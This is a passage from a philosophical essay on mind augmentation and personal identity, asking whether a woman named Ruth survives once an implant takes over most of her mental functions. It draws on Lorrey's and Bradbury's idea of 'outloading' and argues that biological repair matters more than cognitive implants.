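Michael Lorrey argued in November 1996 that once enough capacity had moved to the new hardware, disconnecting the brain would have no discernible effect. Bradbury called the process "outloading". He wrote that as more of the mind grows outside the brain, the brain's survival matters less, and the eventual death of the body would be something like losing a tooth. He thought nobody dies in outloading because thought never fully stops. But continuous thought alone doesn't show that the same person survives, since the running in a relay race is also continuous even though the runners change.

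The figure of 99% can also mislead. Someone with a calculator may already leave 99% of their arithmetic to it, and nobody thinks they live on in the calculator. Yet a small part of the brain can be indispensable: damage to a few cubic centimetres of the brainstem can permanently end consciousness. So it matters which 1% the tissue was still doing. If it was the part that made Ruth conscious, the machine stores a great deal of information but is not conscious.

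Suppose instead that the machine can do everything that matters, including being conscious. It then has a better claim to be Ruth than a scanned copy would. If the implant began nearly blank, her memories of the last fifty years formed there rather than being copied from her brain. But the implant might have a mind that was never Ruth's. The philosopher Wang (2026) raises a similar worry about uploads, arguing that an upload without consciousness is pointless and that if an upload is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* allows for something similar in a cyborg mind that parasitises itself, like a schizophrenic voice that begins quietly and grows louder.

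Defenders of augmentation seem to face an awkward choice. If the implant became part of Ruth, she has lost 1% of herself, and people survive strokes that do more damage than that. If it never became part of her, she spent fifty years next to a clever machine without getting any cleverer herself.

They can avoid this problem by saying that some parts of a person matter more than others. Ruth's heart is part of her, but keeping it alive in another body does not keep her alive. The implant could be part of her in the same way, for as long as it serves a living brain. This view is consistent, and it becomes more plausible if we imagine somebody unplugging the implant while the brain is healthy. That would leave a woman with an ordinary mind and very patchy memories of the past fifty years, and a machine that remembers nearly all of them. There would be two survivors, as there were after the harmless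 scan. Anyone who said then that the one with the brain was Ruth has to say the same here, and also that she dies when her brain does, however little it was doing.

Someone who holds this view has to put biological repair before every device in the programme, because Ruth needs it to stay alive, whereas the implants can only make her cleverer.
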